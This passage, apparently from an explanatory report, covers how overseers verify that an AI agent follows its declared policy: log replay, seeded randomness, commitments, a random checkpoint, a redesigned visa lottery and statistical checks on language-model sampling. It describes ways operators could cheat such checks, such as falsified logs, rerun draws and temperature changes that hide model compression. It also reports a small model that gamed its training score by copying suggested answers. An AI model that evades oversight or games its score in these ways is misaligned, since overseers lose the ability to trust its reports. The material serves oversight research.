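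If the policy uses accumulated reward, the overseer also has to recompute the totals at each step. Suppose an agent's declared policy is to serve the goal with the smaller total, and goal 1 if the totals are equal. A replay might look like this:

| Step | Recomputed total | Policy prescribes | Agent served | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Goal 1 | Goal 1 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | Goal 2 | Goal 2 | (0, 4) |
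| 3 | (3, 5) | Goal 1 | Goal 1 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 5) | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | (0, 3) |

The mismatch at step 4 proves that the agent departed from its policy, if the log is accurate.

### What the log must hold and who must vouch for it

The log must record the starting totals as well as the states, actions and rewards at every step. The overseer also needs the exact version of the policy, including its discount factor and its rule for breaking ties. If the agent tracks something other than rewards received, such as expected rewards or how much of a limit remains, the overseer must be able to recompute that too.

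One missing reward can make a violation impossible to prove. If the log above lacked the reward from step 2, an overseer could not rule out that it was (0, 2). With that reward, the totals would have been (3, 3) before step 3 and (4, 3) before step 4, and all four actions would have followed the policy.

Rounding can make an overseer wrongly conclude that the agent broke its policy. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives slightly more than 0.6, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If a policy switches goals when a total exceeds 0.6, an agent and an overseer that add the same rewards in different orders can disagree about whether to switch. The declared policy should therefore fix the order of addition and the rounding, or use whole numbers.

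An agent that writes its own log could hide a violation by recording false rewards. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, that addresses part of this problem. Under PeerReview, each computer in a network keeps a tamper-evident log of its inputs, outputs and messages, so that others can detect later changes. Any other computer can request the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software.

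A tamper-evident log does not reveal readings that were false when recorded, so someone other than the agent's operator should run a separate reward sensor and sign its readings. An outside party should also number the runs, because otherwise the operator could delete a bad run and submit a log with no visible gap.

### How many observations a randomized policy takes

A single action proves that an agent departed from a randomized policy only if the policy gives that action zero probability. For example, suppose a commuter's policy is to pick at random between two plans, "always try for the train" and "try twice, then cycle". Neither plan allows cycling after a third failed attempt, so one such trip proves that the commuter broke the policy.

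In other cases, the overseer has to compare frequencies. Suppose the policy picks an action with probability p₀ in some situation, and the overseer wants to detect an agent that picks it with probability p₁. A common standard allows a 5% chance of flagging a conforming agent and requires an 80% chance of detecting the other one. The number of independent observations needed is about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

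If an agent declares that it will pick an action 50% of the time, an overseer needs about 194 observations to distinguish that rate from 60%. The overseer would flag the agent if it picked the action 83 times or fewer, or 111 times or more. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 19,600 observations, because a gap one tenth as large requires about 100 times as much data.

These numbers apply to each situation separately. If the policy depends on accumulated reward, every combination of state and totals may be a separate situation, and many of them may never come up 194 times. Testing many situations also produces false alarms. With 1,000 situations and a 5% error rate in each, the overseer would flag about 50 even if the agent followed its policy in all of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the overseer would need about 600 observations per situation instead of 194.

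If an action does not occur in n independent trials, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. An action with probability p is absent from all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a forbidden action show only that its rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000 trials without the action.

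### What pooling and correct frequencies hide

Pooling several situations gives the overseer more data, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the policy calls for a fair coin toss in two situations that are equally common. An agent that picks the first action 60% of the time in one and 40% in the other picks it 50% of the time overall, so no amount of pooled data will reveal the problem.

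Pooling data across situations can also make an agent that follows its policy look suspicious. If the policy picks an action 90% of the time in situation A and 10% of the time in situation B, the pooled rate is 50% when both are equally common and 70% when A makes up three quarters of the cases. To avoid both errors, the overseer can square the difference between the observed and declared rates in each situation and add up the squares, which cannot cancel out.

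Even if the frequencies are correct in every situation, someone may have manipulated individual draws. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a dishonest official who tosses many fair coins in advance and then chooses which case gets which result, perhaps by reordering the cases.

A computer also makes it easy to rerun a lottery until the preferred person wins. Someone with a 1% chance of winning has about a 95% chance of winning at least once in 300 runs. Kroll and colleagues note that a program can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes, while a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few per hour. If the operator publishes only the last run, the result could also have come from an honest lottery.

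### Why reading the code is not enough

An overseer can't confirm that the agent followed its declared policy just by reading its published code. In a post for the London School of Economics, Kroll explains that a reviewer can confirm that a program generates a random number but cannot reproduce the number it generated. That number may have depended on the time of day, network traffic or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate. The code also doesn't show that the operator used it to produce the announced result.

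Kroll and colleagues propose calculating all of a program's random values from one recorded random number, called a *seed*. These values look random, but the same seed always produces the same values, so anyone with the seed can replay a randomized program as if it were deterministic.

In the two-step example, suppose the declared policy is to toss a fair coin. The agent could calculate a number between 0 and 1 from the seed, the run number and the step number, then pick (4, 0) if the result is below 0.5 and (0, 4) otherwise. If the result is 0.31 and the agent picks (0, 4), that single action proves a violation. Including the run and step numbers prevents the agent from skipping a draw or using it for a different decision.

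The overseer still has to know that nobody chose the seed to get a particular result or changed the policy after seeing the seed. A *cryptographic commitment* helps with both. To make one, the sender publishes a short code that is calculated from a file but reveals nothing about it. Later, the sender releases the file and an opening key, and anyone can check that they match the code. The sender cannot feasibly find a different file that also matches.

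A sender can still seal something meaningless in the envelope or refuse to open it. An overseer would then know that the sender had misbehaved, but not what the sender was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the overseer could punish the sender and assume the worst about what was hidden.

### The random checkpoint

In a second Princeton CITP post, which Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) quotes at length, Felten applied commitments to airport security. Suppose the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, wants to search 5% of them at random. Passengers should not know in advance whether officers will search them, but should be able to check afterward that the choice was random. The scheme works as follows:

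1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a second number, Q.
3. The TSA adds the two numbers to get the day's key, K = R + Q.
4. When a passenger gives a name, the TSA applies a public *selection function* to the name and K. For any key, the function selects about 5% of names in a pattern that looks random. An officer announces the result.
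5. At the end of the day, the TSA opens its commitment to R. Passengers can then calculate K, apply the function to their own names and compare the result with what the officer announced.

Varma, in *Accountable algorithms*, summarizes that R makes the selection unpredictable and Q makes it random. Without R, passengers could calculate the key as soon as they saw the dice, and without Q, the TSA could pick a key that selected the people it wanted to search.

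The TSA must commit to R before the officials roll the dice. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 999 and sums above 999 start again from 0. If R is 417 and the dice give 805, the key is 222. Since the TSA has already committed to 417, fair dice make every key equally likely. But if the officials rolled 805 first, they could get any key they wanted by choosing R afterward.

A real system needs far more than 1,000 possible keys. With only 1,000, an attacker who learned that officers had selected three particular passengers could test every key and keep only those that select all three. Each selected name rules out about 95% of the wrong keys, so on average only about 0.1 wrong keys would remain. The attacker would probably know the day's key and could predict every later search that day.

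The scheme also depends on who checks, because people whom officers wrongly let through have no reason to complain, unlike those searched improperly. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about any system in which people check only their own cases. An overseer who wants to detect favoritism therefore needs the complete list of names and results.

### The redesigned visa lottery

Kroll, Felten and their coauthors apply similar methods to the US Diversity Visa Lottery. The State Department uses the lottery to award 50,000 permanent-resident visas each year to people from countries with relatively few recent immigrants to the United States. A program puts the applicants from each region in random order, and officials select people from the top of each list and check whether they are eligible.

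In the 2012 lottery, the department announced incorrect results because of programming errors and poor management. Some applicants also suspect that the government favors certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from those who think they secretly worked for the United States. The department could not easily disprove these suspicions, because the program drew its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could reproduce them. It also could not publish the applications, which are private.

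Kroll and colleagues propose the following redesign:

- The department publishes a commitment to its program long before the draw, and a commitment to all the applications.
- It calculates the seed from several sources, such as a number drawn at a public ceremony, a number the department committed to earlier and data from each application.
- It publishes the results with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the proof shows that the committed program, applied to the committed applications, produces the announced results.

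Applicants can check the proof without seeing anyone else's application. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the department to open the commitments.

The same design could work for an agent whose developer wants to keep its policy secret. The developer would commit to the policy, the agent's inputs and its actions, then prove that they match. The proof would show only that the agent followed the policy on those inputs, not that the inputs were true or complete. In the visa lottery, for example, the department could add fictitious applicants and give their places to people it favored. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is difficult and point to methods from electronic voting.

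Someone could also rig the seed. Dice can be weighted, and lottery balls can be chilled so that the person drawing them can pick them out by touch. An employee of an American lottery association went to prison for installing software that let him predict the winning numbers. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining values from several contributors, so that the seed is random if at least one of them chose randomly.

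The operator must also fix the list of cases and their order before anyone knows the seed. Even correcting mistakes afterward is risky, according to a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, because someone who found an error could wait for the result and report it only if a new draw would help them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, uses a public version of this approach to choose a committee from volunteers. IETF's *Verifiable Random Selection* (2023) calls for announcing in advance the numbered list, the exact method and the future sources of randomness, such as government lotteries, so that anyone can repeat the selection.

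### One draw or many

If an agent chooses its policy by a one-time lottery, the overseer has only one draw to check, whereas an agent that tosses a coin at every step makes 200 draws over 200 steps. The overseer checks the draw, looks up the selected policy and replays the log. The list of policies can be short, since a lottery needs at most one more policy than there are payoffs to match any average result. Committing to the draw also prevents the agent from drawing again if it comes to prefer a different plan partway through.

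A seed narrows the lottery's advantage, because it also fixes every later coin toss. But the overseer then has to recalculate each toss and check that the agent used it for the right decision, whereas a lottery needs only a single roll of public dice.

If the overseer can't check the draw and has to rely on frequencies, the lottery is harder to test because each run provides at most one observation. Suppose the commuter's policy gives each of the two plans a 50% chance. On 7/16 of mornings, the train comes within the first two attempts and the overseer learns nothing about which plan the commuter drew. Telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate would therefore take about 345 mornings, instead of the 194 needed if every morning revealed the plan.

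A lottery also reveals more than step-by-step tosses if the draw leaks, because anyone who knows which policy the agent drew can predict its response to every situation for the rest of the run. Learning the result of a single toss reveals only one decision. Felten's checkpoint has the same weakness as the lottery, since someone who learned the key at noon would know which passengers the TSA would search that afternoon. The operator can keep the draw sealed until the run ends, but this delays the check, and observers may still work out the policy from the agent's actions.

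Backes and colleagues point out that revealing a random seed to verify a system's past choices also reveals its future ones. If the system picks a new seed after each check, it can pick one that produces the choices it wants. The researchers' method, CSAR, avoids both problems. Several parties choose the starting number together, and the system derives a chain of numbers from it. Given one number in the chain, outsiders can compute the earlier numbers but not the later ones.

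Consider an example with very small numbers. The public step is to cube a number and take the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can do this, but in the full-sized version only the system has the secret needed to reverse it. Starting from 5, the system reverses the step twice to get 14 and then 20, and it uses a public function to turn each number into a random draw. When the system reveals 20, an auditor applies the public step to get 14, then applies it again to get 5, which confirms the chain. In the full-sized version, the auditor still cannot calculate the next number.

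Backes and colleagues generated each draw in under 20 microseconds and verified it in under 10, using a key size that was standard at the time. However, the system can calculate its future draws, so if its policy lets it choose when to act, it could wait for a favorable one.

### Checking a language model's sampled text

Language models are a practical test of these ideas because they usually generate text by making a random choice at each step. The model first scores every possible *token* (a word or part of a word) based on all the text so far. A sampling program then picks a token at random, favoring high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice.

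A verifier who has the model, the settings, the text and the seed can rerun every choice, but small differences in computer arithmetic can change the results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with no random sampling and produced 80 different outputs. Requiring an exact match would therefore flag many companies that ran the model correctly.

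The Token-DiFR method measures the size of each disagreement. A common way to sample is to add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose tokens A and B have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the program should pick B. If the company's output contains A, the gap is 0.3. Arithmetic differences might explain a gap of 0.001 but probably not one of 0.3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of correctly run copies of the model.

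Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the correct settings, about 95% to 100% of tokens matched exactly, depending on the hardware and software. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because one token is often much more probable than the others. A match on a single token is therefore weak evidence that the seed was correct.

The table gives results for the model that was hardest to check. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens produced with the wrong settings has a higher average gap than a correct batch, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

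| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | Model weights compressed to 4 bits | Stored context compressed to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Detection is harder if the verifier must limit false alarms to 1% of correct batches. When the measure is restricted to that range, the result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens falls from above 0.99 to 0.98, and the small temperature change is undetectable even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the company.

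The experiments also show how a company can manipulate a test based on frequencies. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how improbable the tokens are on average according to the correct model. Compressing a model tends to make its output less probable, but a company can hide this by lowering the temperature. When the temperature was lowered, the simpler test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression. A fixed seed leaves the company little freedom because it usually allows only one token at each step.

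The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also requires the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Because it judges a batch as a whole, it could miss a single altered token, and that token might determine the agent's action.

A large gap does not prove cheating either. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the same public model, at a temperature of zero so that no seed was needed. Two of the high-scoring companies used an older format for the model's instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. An overseer therefore has to establish that both sides were running the same declared policy before treating a mismatch as a violation.

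Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to share the weights, but they are still very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 30 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a response of 2,000 tokens would take around 41 days.

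## How can an overseer check that the declared policy is the right one?

To check that a declared policy is correct, an overseer has to compute what the policy achieves, show that no other policy achieves more, and establish that the utility function and the criterion are the intended ones. The first two are mathematical problems if the overseer has a model of the environment. The third depends on what people intended, which the overseer cannot determine from the agent's behavior.

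### Computing what the policy achieves

Once the overseer adds a policy to a model of the environment, no choices remain. The result is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with known probabilities. If the policy has memory, the states of the chain must include that memory.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) describes such a policy as a machine with memory states. Each state of the resulting Markov chain pairs an environment state with a memory state. In this format, a one-time lottery is a random choice of the initial memory state.

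For the commuter's plan "try twice, then cycle", the memory is the number of failed attempts. Let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be the expected minutes remaining after zero, one and two failures. Then

T₂ = 30

T₁ = 5 + ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 30 = 28.75

T₀ = 5 + ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 28.75 ≈ 27.8.

If the chain can return to an earlier state, the overseer has to solve the equations together. For a commuter who always tries for the train, T = 5 + ¼ × 5 + ¾T, so T = 25.

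Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the overseer computes the average total reward for each goal and applies the utility function to those averages. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) depend on the distribution of the totals, so the Markov chain used for the check must track accumulated reward even if the agent's policy ignores it.

If the chain is too large to analyze exactly, the overseer can simulate it. When utility lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average utility over about 18,400 simulated runs is within 0.01 of the true ESR with 95% confidence, however many states the chain has.

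### Proving that no policy has a higher SER

If the utility function is concave, the developer can supply a short proof that a policy is optimal under SER. Let x* be the policy's average return and let w list the slopes of u at x*, one for each goal. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any other policy's average return x,

u(x) ≤ u(x*) + w · (x − x*).

If no policy has a higher w-weighted return than the declared one, the last term is never positive, and no policy has a higher SER.

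The overseer now only has to check a weighted sum, which is the objective of an ordinary MDP. For this, the developer supplies a number V(s) for each state. In a discounted task, the overseer confirms that for every state s and action a,

V(s) ≥ w · r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

Any numbers that pass this test are upper limits on the weighted return that any policy, including one that uses memory or chance, can achieve from each state. If the limit at the starting state equals the declared policy's weighted return, this proves that no policy can achieve a higher one from that state. The overseer does not need to know how the developer found the weights or the numbers.

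In the two-step example, tossing a fair coin gives an average total of (4, 4). The smaller of two numbers has a kink at that point instead of a single slope, and any non-negative weights that add up to 1 satisfy the tangent inequality. With w = (½, ½), every policy scores

½(2 + 4m) + ½(6 − 4m) = 4,

where m is again the overall probability of picking (4, 0) in the second step. No policy can therefore have an SER above 4, so the coin is optimal. The weights (1, 0) would not have worked, because always picking (4, 0) scores 6 with them. That would not count against the coin, since other weights can still prove it optimal.

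Every policy that is optimal under SER has suitable weights if the agent may randomize and the utility function is concave and finite everywhere. The attainable averages then form a convex set, and a flat boundary can separate them from all averages with higher utility. Main and Randour use the same geometry in their proof about short lotteries.

An overseer can also use weights to bound how far a policy's SER is from the best possible. Suppose the agent picks (4, 0) with probability 0.45. Its average total is (3.8, 4.2) and its SER is 3.8. The weights (½, ½) give an upper bound of 4 on the SER of any policy, so the agent's SER is at most 0.2 below the best.

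The proof fails if the utility function is not concave. For example, if utility is the larger of the two averages, every policy still scores 4 with equal weights, but either fixed choice gives higher utility than flipping the coin.

For limits on averages, the fixed per-unit penalties that Chong and colleagues attach to the limited quantities replace the slopes. A policy is optimal if it meets every limit and no other policy scores higher after these penalties are subtracted. No penalty can be negative, and the penalty must be zero for any limit that the policy does not fully use.

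The machine described earlier makes 10 parts an hour with 8 kilowatts or 4 parts with 2 kilowatts, and must average at most 4 kilowatts. Subtracting one part for each kilowatt used gives 10 − 8 = 2 for a fast hour and 4 − 2 = 2 for a slow hour. Every policy's average output is therefore 2 plus its average power, so no permitted policy can average more than 6 parts an hour. Running fast a third of the time and slow the rest averages exactly 6.

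### Certificates from software

Programs that analyze probabilistic models have had bugs, so an overseer may not want to rely on a program's result alone. Baier and colleagues therefore had the program return a certificate that anyone can check separately. Their method covers questions such as whether some policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error below 0.2.

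If the answer is yes, the certificate lists how often the agent takes each action in each state. The overseer checks that these numbers satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Baier and colleagues note that this is simpler than checking a policy, which would require the overseer to first compute the policy's probabilities from its Markov chain.

If the answer is no, the certificate again uses weights. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. For example, an agent that chooses once between two places can't reach each with probability at least 0.6. Adding the two requirements with a weight of 1 each gives a total probability of at least 1.2, but the total can't exceed 1.

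*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended this to requirements on endless runs, such as serving every request. The method adds finite memory to the state to track each requirement, then certifies every stage of the analysis, including the search for groups of states where the agent can remain forever. A certificate proves a fact about the model, so the overseer still needs evidence that the model matches the real environment.

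### Checking a policy under ESR

Under ESR, the same kind of check runs over the augmented state. The developer supplies a number V(s, c, k) for each state s, accumulated reward c and number of steps left k. The overseer confirms that V equals u(c) when the run ends, and that no action from any (s, c, k) leads to an expected V higher than V(s, c, k). V at the start is then an upper limit on every policy's ESR.

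*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent's goal is to keep its total cost to at most 5. Its first step costs 1 or 3 with equal chance. It then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 6 or 1 with equal chance.

- **After paying 1**, the certain payment brings the total to 4, so success is guaranteed. The value is 1.
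- **After paying 3**, the certain payment would bring the total to 6. The gamble succeeds half the time, so the value is ½.
- **At the start**, the value is the average of the two, ¾.

These three numbers prove that no policy succeeds more than 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the first payment succeeds only half the time, whichever action it prefers.

Sometimes the overseer can avoid the augmented state. If the utility function is concave, a policy's ESR is never higher than its SER, by Jensen's inequality, so any upper bound on SER is also an upper bound on ESR. In the two-step example, the weights (½, ½) show that no policy's SER exceeds 4. The policy of balancing the first reward has an ESR of 4, so it is optimal under ESR as well.

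This shortcut does not always give a tight enough limit. If a third action yields (3, 3), the highest possible SER is 5 but the highest ESR is 4. The overseer could not rule out a policy with an ESR of 4.5 from the weights alone, and would need the augmented state to do so.

### How hard the check can be

A table over the augmented state can be enormous, and Haase and Kiefer proved that this difficulty is sometimes unavoidable. Their problem has these inputs:

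- an MDP in which each step costs a non-negative whole number and every policy is certain to reach a final state
- a condition on the total cost, made by combining statements of the form "the total is at most B" with "and", "or" and "not"
- a probability τ.

The problem is to decide whether some policy meets the condition with probability at least τ. This is an ESR problem in which a run has utility 1 if it meets the condition and 0 otherwise. It is *EXP-complete*, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. If the process can never return to an earlier state, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when the condition is a single budget. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems also take more than polynomial time. The same results hold for deciding whether every policy meets the condition with probability at least τ.

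Even computing what one policy achieves can be hard. If no choices remain and the process never returns to an earlier state, deciding whether the probability is at least τ is *PP-complete*, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

These results depend on how the costs are written. A budget of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but a table of totals may need a million entries for each state. The time needed grows polynomially with the budget but exponentially with the number of digits. If the budget is small, as in the example with a limit of 5, the overseer can fill in the table.

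*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) considers a broader problem, in which an agent maximizes its expected reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping one or more costs within limits. A limit may apply to the average cost, to the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, or to the cost of every run.

Linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time if all the limits apply to averages and the agent may randomize. With other types of limit, finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the agent may randomize. If the agent must be deterministic, finding the best policy is NP-hard with just one limit, and with two limits it is NP-hard to find any policy that meets them.

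Determinism is connected to hardness through the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A deterministic agent that accepts or rejects one item at each step has to solve this problem. If the limit applies to the average weight, a randomizing agent can, for example, take an item with probability 0.4 to use exactly the remaining weight.

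The theorems concern the worst inputs of a given size, so they don't show that a particular policy is hard to check. A developer's problem may be easier because it has small totals, few states or convenient weights. An overseer also rarely needs an exact answer. If the required probability is 0.85 and a simulation gives 0.90 with an error of at most 0.01, the overseer doesn't need a more precise estimate.

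Approximation can also help an overseer check whether a policy is optimal. If the number of limits is fixed and the costs are not too large, McMahan's algorithm runs in polynomial time. It finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted one but may exceed each limit by a small amount ε. No permitted policy of the same type can earn more than this policy, so if the declared policy earns 99% as much, the overseer knows that it is within 1% of the best. But polynomial time can still be long. With a single limit, McMahan's bound on the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states.

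Asking the developer for a certificate shifts much of the overseer's work to the developer, but this can't help in every case. If every correct answer to Haase and Kiefer's general problem had a short certificate that was quick to check, the complexity classes NP and EXP would be equal, which few researchers expect.

### When the overseer has no model

Without a model, the overseer has to learn from actual runs. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) studies how much evidence from runs it takes to certify a policy. At the start of a run, the agent sees a series of reports, such as sensor readings. Some of them give clues to hidden events that its final decision depends on, so the agent has to remember those reports. It is also given a score that may be misleading.

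The learner can pay for two other kinds of evidence. An *audit* reveals a hidden event, as a laboratory test does for a doctor, and a *verification* reveals the outcome after the run. "Audit" here does not mean inspecting the agent.

When training ends, the learner declares a policy and an upper limit on its *regret*, which is the gap between its expected result and that of the best policy. The best policy may use the full history and is allowed as many audits during use as the declared policy. The limit must hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the evidence is weak, the learner must report a large limit.

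Wang proved that some policies cannot be certified without verified outcomes. Suppose a door is safe in one possible world when two hidden sensors agree, and in another when they disagree. The reports, the free score and the audits are the same in both worlds, but every correct decision in one is wrong in the other. A policy's success rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%. If the best policy for each world succeeds 90% of the time, then in one of the worlds a learner that verifies no outcomes has at least a 50% chance of returning a policy with a regret of 0.4 or more, however many audits it runs. Verification is unnecessary only if the learner can tell from other evidence which rule applies.

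### The price of evidence

Audits can still make certification require much less work. In Wang's main example, each of k hidden events is +1 or −1 and has a correlation of γ with one early report. When γ is 0.6, each event matches its report 80% of the time. The correct action depends on the product of all k events.

A verified outcome gives information only about the product of all k relevant reports, and its correlation with that product is just γ^k. An audit reveals a single event, which has a correlation of γ with its own report. The number of observations needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square. Learning from outcomes alone therefore takes on the order of γ^(−2k) observations, while learning with audits takes on the order of γ^(−2). For γ = 0.6 and k = 4, γ^(−2k) is about 60 and γ^(−2) is about 2.8.

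Wang tested both methods in 100 random worlds for each setting, with prices of 0.01 for a run, 0.1 for an audit and 1 for a verification. The table gives median results for γ = 0.6 and 32 early reports:

| Hidden events (k) | Runs with audits | Cost with audits | Runs with outcomes only | Cost with outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 54 | 477 | 482 |
| 2 | 478 | 101 | 1,819 | 1,837 |
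| 3 | 598 | 186 | 5,552 | 5,608 |
| 4 | 598 | 246 | 21,176 | 21,388 |

With four events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much, because it took about 35 times as many runs and each run cost about 2.5 times as much at these prices. Learning from outcomes alone would have been cheaper if an audit had cost more than about nine times as much as a verification. All 3,800 certificates in this part of the study were valid.

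The comparison assumes that the overseer wants to find the exact best policy. With four events and γ = 0.6, the best policy without audits is right only 56.5% of the time, so a random guess has a regret of 0.065. An overseer who accepts a regret of 0.07 could approve random guessing without collecting any evidence.

Wang also trained neural networks, using audits to teach them what to remember. The comparison networks spent about the same amount on evidence but bought only verified outcomes. The table gives typical regret over ten worlds:

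| Task | Outcomes only | With audits |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, two events | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| Corridor, three events | 0.256 | 0.066 |
| Corridor, two events and a long delay | 0.320 | 0.003 |
| Corridor, one audit allowed in use | 0.250 | 0.035 |
| Grid, two events | 0.319 | 0.080 |
| Grid, one audit allowed in use | 0.075 | 0.033 |

In these four corridor tasks, the network trained with audits did better in all ten worlds. In the grid tasks, where the agent also had to find its way to the clues, the differences were not statistically significant. When Wang gave both networks the same total training budget, the ranking reversed in the second grid task, where regret was 0.196 with audits and 0.114 without.

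To certify a trained network, Wang ran it 2,000 times with verified outcomes and calculated a lower limit on its expected result. The limit was correct for 551 of 560 networks. To convert this into a limit on regret, an overseer must also know how well the best policy could do. Wang could calculate that because the test worlds were artificial. In a real environment, an overseer may know only that no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time. A policy known to succeed 75% of the time would then have a certified regret limit of 0.25, even if it were the best possible policy.

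The overseer can do better with a list of possible environments that is sure to include the real one. The overseer then only has to rule out environments until one policy does well in all those that remain. Randomization can help. One of Wang's examples has three possible environments and three actions, and each action fails in a different environment and succeeds in the other two. Any fixed action risks a regret of 1, but choosing among the three with equal probability limits the regret to ⅓ in every environment.

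Expert review of single decisions doesn't check whether the declared policy is the right one. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for this kind of review. It presents a method for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check, so that the share of errors that go unreviewed stays near a chosen level. This works if each decision is right or wrong by itself. In the two-step example under ESR, picking (4, 0) is a mistake only after a first reward of (4, 0), so the expert must see that reward. Under SER, neither pick is a mistake by itself, because only the average over many runs matters.

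### Whether the utility function is the intended one

An agent can follow its declared policy perfectly, and that policy can be optimal for the declared utility function, even though the function is wrong. Wang gives an extreme example with a small language model that solved arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a suggested answer that was correct 30% of the time, and the training score partly rewarded copying it. By the end of training, the model's average score was 0.959 out of 1, but its accuracy had fallen from a peak of 82% to 32% and it copied almost every suggestion. An overseer who knew only the score would have judged the policy close to optimal. When Wang corrected the score with verified answers for 5% of the responses, accuracy reached about 98%.

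Verification worked because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. An agent with several goals has no agreed standard for correct behavior until someone decides how to trade the goals off, and an overseer cannot tell from the agent's behavior whether the declared trade-off is the intended one. In the two-step example, balancing the first reward is optimal under both SER and ESR, whether utility is the smaller of the two totals or their product. If utility is the same for every result, every policy is optimal. A developer could therefore choose a utility function after training to justify whatever the agent does. To prevent this, the overseer can require the developer to commit to the utility function and the criterion before training.

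Evidence of what people intended has to come from outside the agent. Contracts and rules, such as the employer's fines for late arrivals, can help, and so can facts about who bears the consequences of each run.

The overseer can also ask the people affected to choose between carefully designed options:

- **Two policies with the same averages.** Balancing and repeating the first reward both average (4, 4), so SER ranks them equally. Someone who strictly prefers balancing is not using SER, whatever the utility function.
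- **A lottery between two equally good plans.** ESR ranks the lottery equal to the plans. Someone who strictly prefers the lottery is not using ESR, unless the result includes the fairness of the draw.
- **Two certain results.** A person who prefers (3, 3) to (2, 6) is not maximizing the product of the totals, and a person who prefers (2, 6) is not maximizing the smaller total.

Each answer only narrows the possibilities. In the journey-planning example, the train saves 15 minutes over cycling and costs 6 euros. A commuter with a linear utility who prefers the train must value a minute at 0.40 euros or more, but the choice does not show the exact value. People may also disagree, or be unable to compare some options.

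The overseer may not need to identify the exact utility function if the declared policy is optimal for all the plausible ones. In the two-step example, suppose the evidence shows only that the utility function is concave and treats the goals symmetrically. Every run ends with (8, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 8), and

u(4, 4) ≥ ½u(8, 0) + ½u(0, 8) = u(8, 0).

Balancing always ends with (4, 4), so it is optimal under ESR. It is also optimal under SER, because (4, 4) is the most even average the agent can reach. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know which criterion people intended, but does need evidence that the goals matter equally. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, always picking (4, 0) would have a utility of 4.8, compared with 4 for balancing.

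If the agent can also choose (3, 3), symmetry is no longer enough to show which policy is right. When utility is the smaller of the two totals, always choosing (3, 3) is best under SER and balancing is best under ESR. The overseer can't approve either policy until the people responsible for the agent say whether they care about the average over many runs or the result of each run.

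## How much is lost by insisting on a simpler policy?

A policy without memory or randomization is easier to check, but requiring one can have effects ranging from no loss to preventing the agent from achieving its goal at all. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, give practical reasons for the requirement. A small device may not have room for a large memory. Randomization makes behavior hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging. It is also unpopular in medicine and in product design, where all copies of a product should have the same design.

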